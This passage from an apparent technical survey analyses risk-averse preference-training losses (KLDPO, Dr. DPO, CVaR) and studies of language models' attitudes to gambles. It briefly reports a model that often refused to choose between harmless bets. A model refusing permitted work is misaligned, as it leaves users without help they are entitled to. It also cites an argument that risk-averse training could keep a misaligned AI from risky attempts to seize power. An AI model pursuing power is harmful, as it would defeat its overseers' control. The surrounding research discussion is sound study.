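These figures are unnormalised. In training, KLDPO and Dr. DPO each divide their exponential weights by a common factor, which leaves the ratios within a column unchanged. A pair at p = 0.1 counts 9 times as much as a pair at p = 0.9 under DPO and 81 times as much under KLDPO. The two pairs count equally under Dr. DPO.

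The three methods treat well-ranked pairs almost identically but differ on badly ranked ones. Under DPO, the influence of a single pair levels off at 1 as p falls. Under KLDPO, it grows without limit before normalisation. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 gives the most influence to pairs at p = 0.5 and almost none to a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label, so that pair's own gradient will rarely correct the ranking. The peak lies at p = 1/(1 + β′), so reducing β′ to 0.5 moves it to 0.67, among pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

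At a temperature of 1, both objectives have familiar equivalents. Since exp(−ℓ) = p, Dr. DPO maximises the average probability of the labels, whereas DPO maximises the average log-probability. In a dataset of n pairs, a single pair can lower Dr. DPO's average by at most 1/n, but a very bad pair can lower DPO's by any amount. KLDPO minimises the average of 1/p. If u is the reward gap that the model implies between the preferred and rejected answers, then 1/p = 1 + exp(−u), so KLDPO also minimises the average of exp(−u). This is the exponential loss used in the classification algorithm AdaBoost.

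Before the first update, p is 0.5 on every pair, so all three methods take the same step, apart from an overall scale. The weights depend on how the trained model differs from the reference model on each pair, so a pair that the reference model ranks badly starts with the same weight as any other. It gains weight under KLDPO, or loses it under Dr. DPO, only if training on the other pairs leaves its p lower than theirs.

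### From the objective to the training loop

KLDPO's theory fixes the radius of the ball, but its algorithm fixes τ. In each step, the algorithm

1. computes the DPO loss on every pair in the batch,
2. subtracts the average loss, divides by τ and exponentiates to get the weights,
3. adds up the losses using those weights, and
4. updates the model by gradient descent on the weighted sum.

Subtracting the average divides every weight by the same number, so it has no effect once the weights are normalised. Xu and colleagues derive equations that determine τ from the radius and the current losses, but they leave these equations out of the algorithm and treat τ as a fixed setting to tune. The size of the ball therefore changes from batch to batch.

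The opponent also acts on each batch separately and can reweight only the pairs in that batch. With one pair per batch, the weight is always 1 and the method is plain DPO. Small batches are a practical concern because large training runs split each batch across many processors. Xu and colleagues found that weights based on each processor's few losses were very noisy, so they added a step that gathers the losses from all processors. They describe this as a way to get a better average loss. But normalising the weights cancels the average, so gathering helps only if the normalising sum also runs over all the processors, or if the code doesn't normalise the weights. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, also build their set of permitted distributions from the losses in a small batch, but they apply the worst case to single tokens (word fragments).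 They aim to prevent failures caused by small changes in a prompt's wording.

The KLDPO experiments use temperatures from 1 down to 0.005. At τ = 0.005, KLDPO comes close to training only on the worst pair in each batch. In a batch of 128 pairs, a pair gets at least half of the total weight if its loss exceeds every other by 0.024, which is about the difference in loss between p = 0.500 and p = 0.512.

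The effect of τ depends on β, which determines how far apart the losses are. Near p = 0.5, the loss is approximately 0.69 − u/2, where u is β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the relative odds of the two answers. If training has raised the odds in favour of the preferred answer by a factor ten times larger for one pair than for another, the pair with the smaller increase gets more weight. With β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, as in the larger Llama runs, it gets about ten times the weight of the other pair. With β = 0.1 and τ = 1, as in the mildest of the small experiments, it gets only 12% more. A factor of ten in the odds is a small difference between answers that are hundreds of tokens long, so the Llama runs are far more risk-averse than the small experiments.

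The algorithm leaves one further choice open. Its weights depend on the model's parameters, and Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the gradient in step 4 treats them as constants. It should. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of a tilted loss is the weighted average of the individual gradients, with nothing added for changes in the weights. If the gradient instead passes through the weights wᵢ, each pair's gradient has the coefficient

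wᵢ (1 + (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/τ),

where ℓ̄ is the weighted average loss. The coefficient is negative for any pair whose loss is more than τ below ℓ̄. Take a batch of three pairs with p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and let τ = 1. Constant weights give the coefficients 0.08, 0.15 and 0.76. Letting the gradient through gives −0.06, −0.03 and 1.09, so the update would actively worsen the first two pairs in order to improve the third. Anyone who reimplements KLDPO from the published pseudocode has to get this right.

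Dr. DPO avoids the problem because its code never computes the weights explicitly. The official implementation, *Dr. DPO*, replaces the line that averages the losses with one that exponentiates the negated losses, averages them, takes the logarithm and multiplies by −β′. Differentiating that expression produces the correct weights. Batch size still matters, though. The published training command splits 64 pairs across two accumulation steps on a machine with four processors. Unless the code gathers losses across the processors, each average covers only eight pairs, so a pair with a flipped label is weighted against only seven others.

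### KLDPO under shifted preferences

In their smallest experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue short texts from a dataset of emotional messages. A second copy of GPT-2 scored each continuation for emotions including anger and fear. They combined the anger and fear scores into a single reward, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and drew preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model. After training, they tested every model on mixtures of the two scores ranging from all fear to all anger.

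DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, and its reward dropped sharply as the weight on anger grew. At temperatures between 0.5 and 1, KLDPO's reward stayed roughly level across the range and beat DPO's once the preferences had shifted. This setup favours reweighting because the labels were drawn at random from a mixture that gave anger some weight, so the data contained pairs in which the angrier text was preferred. The opponent could give those pairs more weight to imitate the test population.

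The next experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 objectives. Xu and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset and labelled them using two equally weighted objectives, such as truthfulness and complexity. They did this for three pairs of objectives, then scored the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall rating. KLDPO scored higher than DPO on all five measures in all three settings. This result is harder to credit to robustness alone, because a method that gives up some performance on its training objective to gain elsewhere should score lower on that objective, yet KLDPO also did better on objectives it had trained on. It may have optimised the reward more effectively in the same number of epochs.

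In the largest experiment, the test tasks differ most from the training data. For each HelpSteer2 prompt, Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers and paired the one that ArmoRM rated highest with the one it rated lowest. They tested three sizes of Llama model on the six benchmarks of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which are IFEval (following explicit instructions), MATH (competition mathematics), MuSR (reasoning about long stories), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU (broad knowledge).

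| Benchmark | 1B, DPO | 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
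| MuSR | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Scores rise substantially on IFEval at every model size and on MATH for the two bigger models, but they fall on MuSR. The 8B model's MuSR score drops from 0.44 to about 0.35, mostly because it does worse on stories about where people believe objects are (0.40 to 0.26) and how to allocate a team's work (0.35 to between 0.24 and 0.28). Its score on murder mysteries, the third kind of story, barely changes.

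KLDPO's lead over DPO on MATH is probably due as much to harm from DPO as to the merits of KLDPO. After DPO, the 8B model solved 4% of the hard algebra problems, while the 1B model from the same line solved 14%. This suggests that DPO damaged the larger model's mathematical ability, or at least its tendency to give answers in the expected format. KLDPO's score of 42 to 44% would then partly reflect ability the model already had. Scores from before fine-tuning would settle the matter, but the results don't include them. Xu and colleagues tried DPO at several stopping points but only at β = 0.01, so a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model might also have prevented the damage.

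The labels also suit a risk-averse method unusually well. Each pair consists of the best and worst of ten answers as scored by a single reward model, so few labels are likely to be wrong by that model's standards. A high loss therefore usually comes from a pair that the language model hasn't learned yet. Human labels would include more plain errors, and at τ = 0.005 a single error could dominate the update for a whole batch.

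All these scores are averages over many ordinary prompts. ArmoRM has a safety objective, but it isn't among the five reported measures, and none of the six leaderboard benchmarks tests how often a model produces rare, harmful outputs. The experiments provide evidence about shifts in preferences and general ability.

### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 conversations between people and an assistant, each ending in two answers and a human label showing which is preferred. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 0 to 40% of the training pairs. They kept β at 0.1 and β′ at 1. Preference accuracy is the percentage of test pairs that the trained model ranks the same way as the label. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the trained model's answer to the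 one the human annotator chose.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flipped | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

The rDPO method corrects the DPO loss for an estimated rate of flipped labels. Dr. DPO needs no such estimate and still does better than rDPO at every noise level. Its accuracy is 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than DPO's, with the largest gap at 30% noise.

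Dr. DPO beats the human-chosen answers more often after training with 40% of the labels flipped (61.7%) than with none flipped (56.7%). This is odd, because random flips add no information about what people want, and the model's accuracy fell by more than 7 points over the same range. The rise is probably not a fluke of one evaluation, because the win rate also rose, from 53.6% to 56.7%, in a second comparison at a temperature of 0.7. (This temperature controls the randomness of text generation and is unrelated to τ.) Wu and colleagues don't explain the rise. Noise may have kept the model from drifting too far towards answers that GPT-4 dislikes. Whatever the cause, the win rate must depend on something besides how well the model recovered the true labels, so the 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% noise is weaker evidence of noise resistance than it looks. The accuracy figures are more direct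 evidence, and they show smaller gains.

Dr. DPO also gives better results when no labels have been deliberately flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels already in the dataset, which is plausible because the Cleanlab check flagged many HH labels. But averaging probabilities instead of log-probabilities also changes the training in other ways, and we can't tell from the better results alone which change was responsible. The best value of β′ did fall as the share of flipped labels grew, which supports the noise explanation because one would expect this if the weights were screening out bad pairs.

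Dr. DPO also did better in other settings. On Llama 2 13B, its win rate was 63.7%, against 59.1% for DPO and 60.5% for rDPO. In summarising Reddit posts, it was 71.3% against 46.7% at a sampling temperature of 0.5, but only 27.8% against 21.3% at a temperature of 1. When Wu and colleagues corrupted the text instead of the labels, by masking or replacing up to 15% of the tokens, the gain in accuracy was smaller, between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

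As with KLDPO, the main measures are averages, so a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 could change the win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. The experiments also flipped labels at random, at the same rate for every kind of pair, which makes a high loss a fairly good sign of a wrong label. They never include a small group of correctly labelled pairs that disagree with the majority. Such pairs would also have high losses, so Dr. DPO would give them less weight too.

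## What the exponential weighting does to the trained model

KLDPO gives badly ranked pairs more weight, and Dr. DPO gives them less. How this changes the model's answers depends mainly on how freely the model can fit one preference pair without affecting its fit to the others. If it can fit each pair separately, a risk-averse loss leaves it closer to the reference model than DPO would.

### When the model can fit each pair separately

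The following derivation starts from the KLDPO and Dr. DPO objectives but isn't taken from the papers on them. It assumes that many annotators have compared the same two answers, that the model can set p for this pair without changing p for any other pair, and that training reaches the minimum of the objective.

Let q be the fraction of annotators who prefer answer 1, and p the probability that the model assigns to that preference. The loss is −log p on a fraction q of the labels and −log(1 − p) on the rest. At a fixed τ, minimising entropic risk means minimising

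E[exp(ℓ/τ)] = q p^(−1/τ) + (1 − q)(1 − p)^(−1/τ).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

q p^(−1/τ − 1) = (1 − q)(1 − p)^(−1/τ − 1).

Collecting the powers and taking logarithms, with logit(u) = log(u/(1 − u)), leaves

logit p = logit(q) / (1 + 1/τ).

For very large τ, the formula gives p = q, as in DPO. With q = 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. Setting τ = 1 halves the log-odds, so the odds fall to 3 to 1 and p falls to 0.75. The opponent has then reweighted the labels so that 75% favour answer 1, and the model's prediction matches this reweighted dataset rather than the real one. Over a whole dataset, the exponential average is a sum with one such term per pair, so the formula holds for every pair. For a KL ball, it holds with the τ that the ball implies.

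To see what this does to the answers, recall that logit p is β times the log of the factor by which training has changed the two answers' relative odds. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, logit(q) is the gap between the answers' rewards, and the trained policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / (β(1 + 1/τ)) ).

KLDPO has the same solution as DPO with β multiplied by 1 + 1/τ. When β = 0.1, q = 0.9 and τ = 1, KLDPO changes the relative odds by a factor of about 59,000, compared with 3.5 billion under DPO.

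The risk-averse objective keeps the trained model closer to the reference model than DPO does, which is safer only if the reference model behaves better than the preference labels would make it behave. For example, if the reference model often complies with a dangerous request and 90% of annotators prefer a refusal, the risk-averse objective raises the odds of refusal by less than DPO does. The formula never reverses a ranking, since p is above 0.5 exactly when q is.

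Dr. DPO has the opposite sign. It maximises q p^(1/β′) + (1 − q)(1 − p)^(1/β′), and for β′ above 1 the same steps give logit p = logit(q)/(1 − 1/β′). At β′ = 2 the model behaves as if β had been halved. At β′ = 1 or below, the maximum lies at an endpoint, so the model assigns a preference probability of 1 to whichever response the majority prefers.

| Share preferring answer 1 (q) | KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | KLDPO, τ = 1 | DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ ≤ 1 |
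|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.509 | 0.551 | 0.6 | 0.692 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.550 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.603 | 0.909 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Equivalent β | 11β | 2β | β | β/2 | 0 in effect |

The last column helps explain why Dr. DPO tolerates flipped labels. Flipping 40% of the labels at random turns a 90% majority into a 58% majority. DPO's p drops to 0.58, and KLDPO's at τ = 1 drops to 0.54. With Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, the setting Wu and colleagues used in their main test, p still goes to 1, because random flips at any rate below half leave the majority in place. The drawback is that a 51% majority has the same effect as a unanimous one. Real training runs stop well before p reaches 1, so the methods differ less in practice.

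In the GPT-2 experiment, where Xu and colleagues shifted the test preferences, KLDPO's reward stayed level at temperatures between 0.5 and 1. By the formula, using those temperatures in the fully flexible case is equivalent to using DPO with a β two to three times larger. A model that moves less towards the training preferences should lose less when preferences change, so the larger effective β may partly explain why the reward stayed level. Comparing KLDPO with DPO at the larger β would show how much the opponent adds.

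### When pairs compete, or the model memorises them

A language model shares its parameters across all pairs, so fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse. In the earlier example, the lopsided model ranks type B's pairs incorrectly, while the even model ranks them correctly. DPO favours the lopsided model and KLDPO at τ = 1 favours the even one, so the risk-averse loss reverses a ranking here. Raising β couldn't reverse it, since that would only move p on type B's labels from 0.25 towards 0.5.

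Xu and colleagues prove their guarantees for a setting of this kind, assuming a policy that scores answers on a fixed list of features with coefficients of limited size. The error in the estimated coefficients shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The guarantee covers how accurately one can find the solution to the robust objective, but not whether that solution suits a particular minority.

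At the other extreme, a model may have enough parameters to fit every label perfectly. Many preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single label. The observed q is then 0 or 1, its logit is infinite, and dividing by 1 + 1/τ leaves it infinite. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, study this situation for any method that minimises a weighted average of losses, including methods that change the weights at every step. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the plain average.)

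The simplest case Zhai and colleagues consider is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each update adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the size of those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits all the examples, so every method that reaches zero error ends with the same parameters. They checked this with 784 parameters and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Plain training, fixed extra weight on the rare digit, and a robust method that keeps raising the weight of the worse-fitted group all produced the same parameters.

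DPO uses the logistic loss, which approaches zero only as the parameters grow without limit. For this loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters converges to the max-margin classifier regardless of the example weights, provided the weights settle at values above zero. The max-margin classifier separates the hardest example by as much as possible for a given parameter size, so unweighted training already favours the worst-fitted example if it runs long enough. KLDPO's weights meet this condition if every loss goes to zero, because exp(ℓ/τ) then approaches 1 for every pair and the method turns into DPO. Dr. DPO might not meet this condition, because its weight on a badly misranked pair can fall almost to zero.

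A penalty for moving away from the starting parameters changes the result only if it is strong enough to damage the fit. In the six-image experiment, a penalty of 0.1 did not change where the methods ended. A penalty of 10 changed where they ended, but the training loss no longer reached zero. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks with the logistic loss.

These results describe linear models and very wide networks after long training. Preference fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data, and the weighting can matter over such a short run. But Zhai and colleagues also point to large comparisons on real tasks in which robust methods did not significantly outperform plain training, even with early stopping. *Contextures* (2025), which restates the linear result, notes that deleting examples would change the end point even though reweighting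 them doesn't, so for a model that memorises its data, whether an example is in the dataset matters more than how heavily the loss weights it.

### Pairs, prompts, answers and rewards

The shrinkage in the first derivation came entirely from annotators disagreeing about the same pair. If the objective instead averages the loss over annotators before applying the exponential across prompts, each prompt's average loss is lowest at p = q, so a fully flexible model reaches the DPO solution.

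Randomness can also come from the model's own sampling. With one prompt, a known reward r for each answer, and no KL penalty, a risk-averse developer maximises the certainty equivalent −τ log E_π[exp(−r/τ)], which is the same as minimising E_π[exp(−r/τ)]. This expectation is the average of exp(−r/τ) over answers, weighted by their probabilities, so the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. A risk-neutral developer would choose the same policy, so it removes the sampling risk without reducing expected reward. For example, if two answers have rewards 1 and 0, an even mixture is worth 0.5 to the risk-neutral developer and 0.38 to the risk-averse one at τ = 1, but both value the better answer at 1 and choose it.

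With a KL penalty, randomising less has a cost, and the attitude to risk starts to matter. The best policy then satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(−c exp(−r(x, y)/τ)),

where c is a positive number that depends on β, τ and the policy itself. As the reward rises, the last factor levels off at 1, so very high rewards earn little extra probability. A very low reward costs an answer almost all of its probability.

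Uncertainty about the reward of a given answer has a stronger effect, because the model can't remove it by always giving that answer. Suppose a plain answer has a certain reward of 1. A bolder answer has a reward of 1.5 nine times in ten, but one time in ten it misleads the user and the reward is −2. The bolder answer has the higher mean, 1.15, but its certainty equivalent at τ = 1 is only 0.06, so the risk-averse objective favors the plain answer. Most people would call this caution, and it requires a model of what could go wrong with each answer, which a single preference label doesn't supply.

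| What varies | Effect of risk aversion on a fully flexible model |
|---|---|
| Annotators' labels on the same pair | Stays nearer the reference model |
| Prompts | None |
| The model's sampled answers, with known rewards | None without a KL penalty |
| The reward of a given answer | Can switch to an answer with a lower mean and a smaller downside |

### Constant absolute risk aversion and the scale of the loss

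Economists usually describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which converts wealth w into a value that the decision maker averages over possible outcomes. Entropic risk corresponds to the utility function u(w) = −exp(−αw), with α = 1/τ. This function has the property that Howard and Matheson assumed, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). The decision maker treats a gamble the same way however rich they already are, because extra wealth multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when they compare two options.

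*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with α = 0.01 per dollar. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, E[exp(−0.01X)] is 0.684, and the certainty equivalent is −100 log 0.684, or about $38. An agent with this utility takes the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39.

"Constant" means that risk aversion doesn't change with wealth, though its effect still depends on the size of the gamble. With α still at 0.01, a 50% chance of $1 is worth 49.9 cents, almost its expected value, but a 50% chance of $10,000 is worth only $69. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which argues for training AI agents to have CARA preferences over resources, gives an example with α = 0.000001. That agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001, but it would prefer a 51% chance of about $4 million to a 50%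 chance of any sum, however large.

The effect of τ in a training loss depends on how much the losses differ. If two equally common pairs have losses that differ by 0.02, τ = 1 gives the pair with the higher loss 50.5% of the weight. If the losses differ by 2, it gets 88%. With a fixed τ, the objective therefore becomes more risk-averse as the losses spread out during training. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its length changes the spread, as does changing β, so a developer who does either has to choose τ again. To interpret a τ from another paper, a developer also needs to know the typical range of losses in that paper.

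### A model's own choices between gambles

None of this determines how the trained model behaves when someone asks it to choose between two bets. Its choices depend on what the labels favour, and a risk-averse loss can even make them less cautious. Suppose that the reference model picks the safer of two bets 20% of the time, that 90% of the labels favour the safer bet, and that β = 1. By the shrinkage formula, DPO multiplies the odds of the safer bet by 9, and the model picks it 69% of the time. KLDPO at τ = 1 multiplies them by 3, which gives 43%. Dr. DPO at β′ = 2 multiplies them by 81, which gives 95%. The risk-averse loss has produced the least cautious of the three models. (At β = 0.1, all three would pick the safer bet almost every time.)

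Ordinary DPO can teach a model a wide range of attitudes to gambles. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, generated pairs of lotteries and used a chosen utility function to label which one was preferred. Their targets included two CARA functions and a strongly risk-seeking one. After DPO on these pairs, six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters agreed with their targets on 85 to 98% of new lotteries. The targets themselves would have scored 94 to 100%, because the labels were partly random. With four lotteries to choose from instead of two, agreement was 71 to 94%. Putting up to 40 example choices in the prompt instead of training the models did not help.

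The trained models' new attitude to risk was mostly limited to money. Wang and colleagues gave them a questionnaire on five kinds of risk, and the answers differed much more on financial risks than on ethical, social, recreational or health risks. A developer therefore can't count on lottery training to make a model cautious about harmful advice.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, also set a model's attitude to risk directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, one almost risk-neutral and one moderately risk-averse, and its choices between investment portfolios matched both closely. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports success in matching models to personas with no loss of general ability. However, one of its examples is a shift in a fitted parameter from 0.9957 to 1.0066, which is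 too small to matter much in practice.

### How alignment training changes those choices

Training on examples unrelated to gambling can also change how much risk a model takes. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned a Mistral model on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. Before and after training, they offered it $10 and asked how much it would stake on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. The average stake fell from $6.98 to $1.82. Training on harmlessness alone brought it to exactly $5 every time, and training on helpfulness alone to $4.98. When the choice was between a stock index fund and government bonds, with returns from recessions, the proportion put into the index fund fell from 43% to 4%. The model trained on all three qualities staked the least even when it was told to love risk.

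The direction of the change is clear, but the stakes are a poor measure of its size. The bet has an expected gain of zero, so a risk-neutral investor would accept any stake and a risk-averse one should stake nothing. A model that always stakes half may have learned an answer that sounds moderate. Across 30 other models, the average stake also grew roughly in proportion to the money on offer, whereas a CARA investor offered a favourable bet would stake the same number of dollars whatever they had, so CARA doesn't describe these models well.

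Wang and colleagues found a smaller shift when they compared models before and after instruction tuning (training on examples of requests and good responses). On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 27.8 to 25.6 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 26.9 to 22.7, all of which count as average. The models' lottery choices changed more, becoming more regular. The best-fitting utility function predicted 70% of the Llama model's choices before tuning and 94% afterwards, while for the Qwen model the figure rose from 75% to 83%.

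Dhoot and colleagues deliberately trained models to be risk-averse. They described a character with CARA preferences at α = 0.01 in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained another copy, without the description, to give its own answers the same probabilities as the prompted copy did. Forethought wants risk-averse agents because, if misaligned, they should prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky attempt at seizing power. On versions of a gambling benchmark with an altered format, the best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own format. Among Gemma models, the benchmark-trained versions did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question close to its intended point of indifference, and all four character-trained models favoured immediate rewards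 more than before.

Measurements of models as released don't show a steady rise in caution. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between portfolios, answering with a single token, and found all of them risk-averse, by amounts that varied almost fourfold. If the standard deviation of a portfolio returning 10% rose from 10 to 20 percentage points, they estimate that the least averse model would require about 1 percentage point of extra return and the most averse about 4.8.

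Newer models come closer to risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect neutrality, presumably because the offers rise in whole tokens and a model that accepts 10 but refuses 9 switches at about 9.5. They attribute the rise to newer models more often calculating the expected value and choosing by it. This is compatible with Buchanan and Foster's result, since their twelve models were mostly older and had to answer without any working.

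Claude Opus 5 is an exception to the trend. It was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its certainty equivalent varied more when Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the same question. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more risk-averse and often refused to choose. Since models of similar ability differ this much, greater ability alone can't explain the move towards risk neutrality. Training choices are a likely cause, but identifying which ones would require the developers' training data and objectives.

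Other work finds that a model's risk attitude is partly stable and partly dependent on the measure. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), most models kept their relative position across quite different tasks. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) separates dislike of losses from dislike of risk. It finds that dislike of losses fell sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, while dislike of risk did not change significantly.

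None of these experiments trained a model with KLDPO, Dr. DPO or another risk-sensitive loss, so they don't measure how such a loss affects a model's choices. Mikaelson and colleagues also used only gambles with even odds. They note that safety depends more on choices with a small chance of an extreme outcome, and a model that is risk-neutral about a coin flip may not be so about a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

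## How conditional value at risk weighs the tail

KLDPO and Dr. DPO weight every pair by an exponential of its loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead averages the worst fraction α of the losses and gives the rest no weight.

### A threshold and the average beyond it

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. In the earlier example, the loss is 5 with probability 0.01 and 0.1 otherwise. VaR at the 5% level is 0.1, because only 1% of losses are higher, and it would still be 0.1 if the bad loss were 5,000 instead of 5.

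CVaR at the 5% level is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. The bad case, with a loss of 5, makes up one of those five percentage points, and ordinary losses of 0.1 make up the other four, so CVaR is (0.01 × 5 + 0.04 × 0.1)/0.05 = 1.08.

CVaR is often defined, as a shortcut, as the average of all losses at or above VaR. This works for continuous losses but not here, where every loss is at least 0.1 and the shortcut gives the overall mean, 0.149. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) uses CVaR for the shortcut and Expected Shortfall for the average of the worst fraction of losses. Most later authors use CVaR to mean Expected Shortfall.

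Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that finds VaR and minimises CVaR at the same time. It rests on the formula

CVaR = min over t of { t + (1/α) E_P[max(ℓ − t, 0)] }.

Raising t by a small amount δ adds δ to the first term and subtracts δ × P(ℓ > t)/α from the second. This lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction α of losses lie above t, so the best t is VaR. In the example, t = 0.1 gives 0.1 + 20 × 0.01 × 4.9 = 1.08. A developer can minimise over t and the model's parameters together, much as with τ in the KL ball's formula. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), by the same two researchers, extends the theory to losses with finitely many values, which covers any finite dataset.

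### An opponent with a cap on each weight

CVaR is also the value of a game. The opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α:

CVaR = max of E_Q[ℓ] over all Q with Q(z) ≤ P(z)/α for every z.

To see why, take any such Q and any t. Then

E_Q[ℓ] ≤ t + E_Q[max(ℓ − t, 0)] ≤ t + (1/α) E_P[max(ℓ − t, 0)].

Both inequalities become equalities when t is VaR and the opponent raises the weights on the worst losses to the cap until it has used up all the probability.

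*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) describes this as protection against a shift that makes any part of the data up to 1/α times as common. Any group that supplies at least a fraction α of the pairs therefore has an average loss no higher than CVaR, even if nobody has recorded its members. In the annotator example, α = 0.5 lets the opponent double type B's share to 20%, which gives the lopsided model a CVaR of 0.456. CVaR ranks the even model first at any α below 0.87.

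The cap also limits the KL divergence. If Q(z)/P(z) never exceeds 1/α, then

KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)] ≤ log(1/α).

Every distribution the CVaR opponent can choose therefore lies inside the KL ball of radius log(1/α), so CVaR never exceeds EVaR at the same α. Delbaen states the same result for utilities, where the inequality is reversed.

The gap between CVaR and EVaR depends on the shape of the loss distribution. At the 5% level, CVaR of a normally distributed loss lies 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and EVaR lies 2.45 above it. For an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1, CVaR is 4.00 and EVaR is 5.74. In the two-outcome example, they are 1.08 and 3.86. The cap in that example limits the CVaR opponent to a weight of 20% on the bad case, which requires a KL divergence of only 0.43. The KL opponent is allowed a divergence of up to 3.00, so it can raise that weight to 77%.

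The cap helps when losses are heavy-tailed. CVaR of a non-negative loss is at most its mean divided by α, so it is finite whenever the mean is, but the worst-case expected loss over any KL ball is infinite for a power-law loss.

### More severe failures and rarer ones

The next table varies the bad case in the two-outcome example. The last two columns give the bad case's weight under exponential weighting, first at a fixed temperature and then in the KL ball.

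| Bad case | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Its weight in CVaR | Its weight at τ = 1 | Its weight in the ball, ρ = ln 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss 5, 1 in 100 | 1.08 | 20% | 58% | 77% |
| Loss 10, 1 in 100 | 2.08 | 20% | 99.5% | 77% |
| Loss 5, 1 in 1,000 | 0.20 | 2% | 12% | 53% |
| Loss 5, 1 in 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 40% |

Doubling the failure's loss raises CVaR but leaves the failure's weight at 20%. At τ = 1, the same change gives the failure almost all the weight in the objective. The failure's weight in the ball also stays the same, but only because the example has just two possible losses. If another 4% of pairs have a loss of 2, CVaR gives each of them the same weight as a pair with a loss of 5, since both are in the worst 5%. The ball gives the worse pair 40 times as much weight as the other, and 114 times as much if its loss doubles to 10.

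When the failure becomes ten times rarer, its weight in CVaR also falls tenfold, so CVaR gives very rare failures little weight, much as a fixed temperature does. To give half the weight to a failure that occurs once in 10,000 pairs, a developer would have to set α to 0.0002, and then only one pair in 5,000 would affect training.

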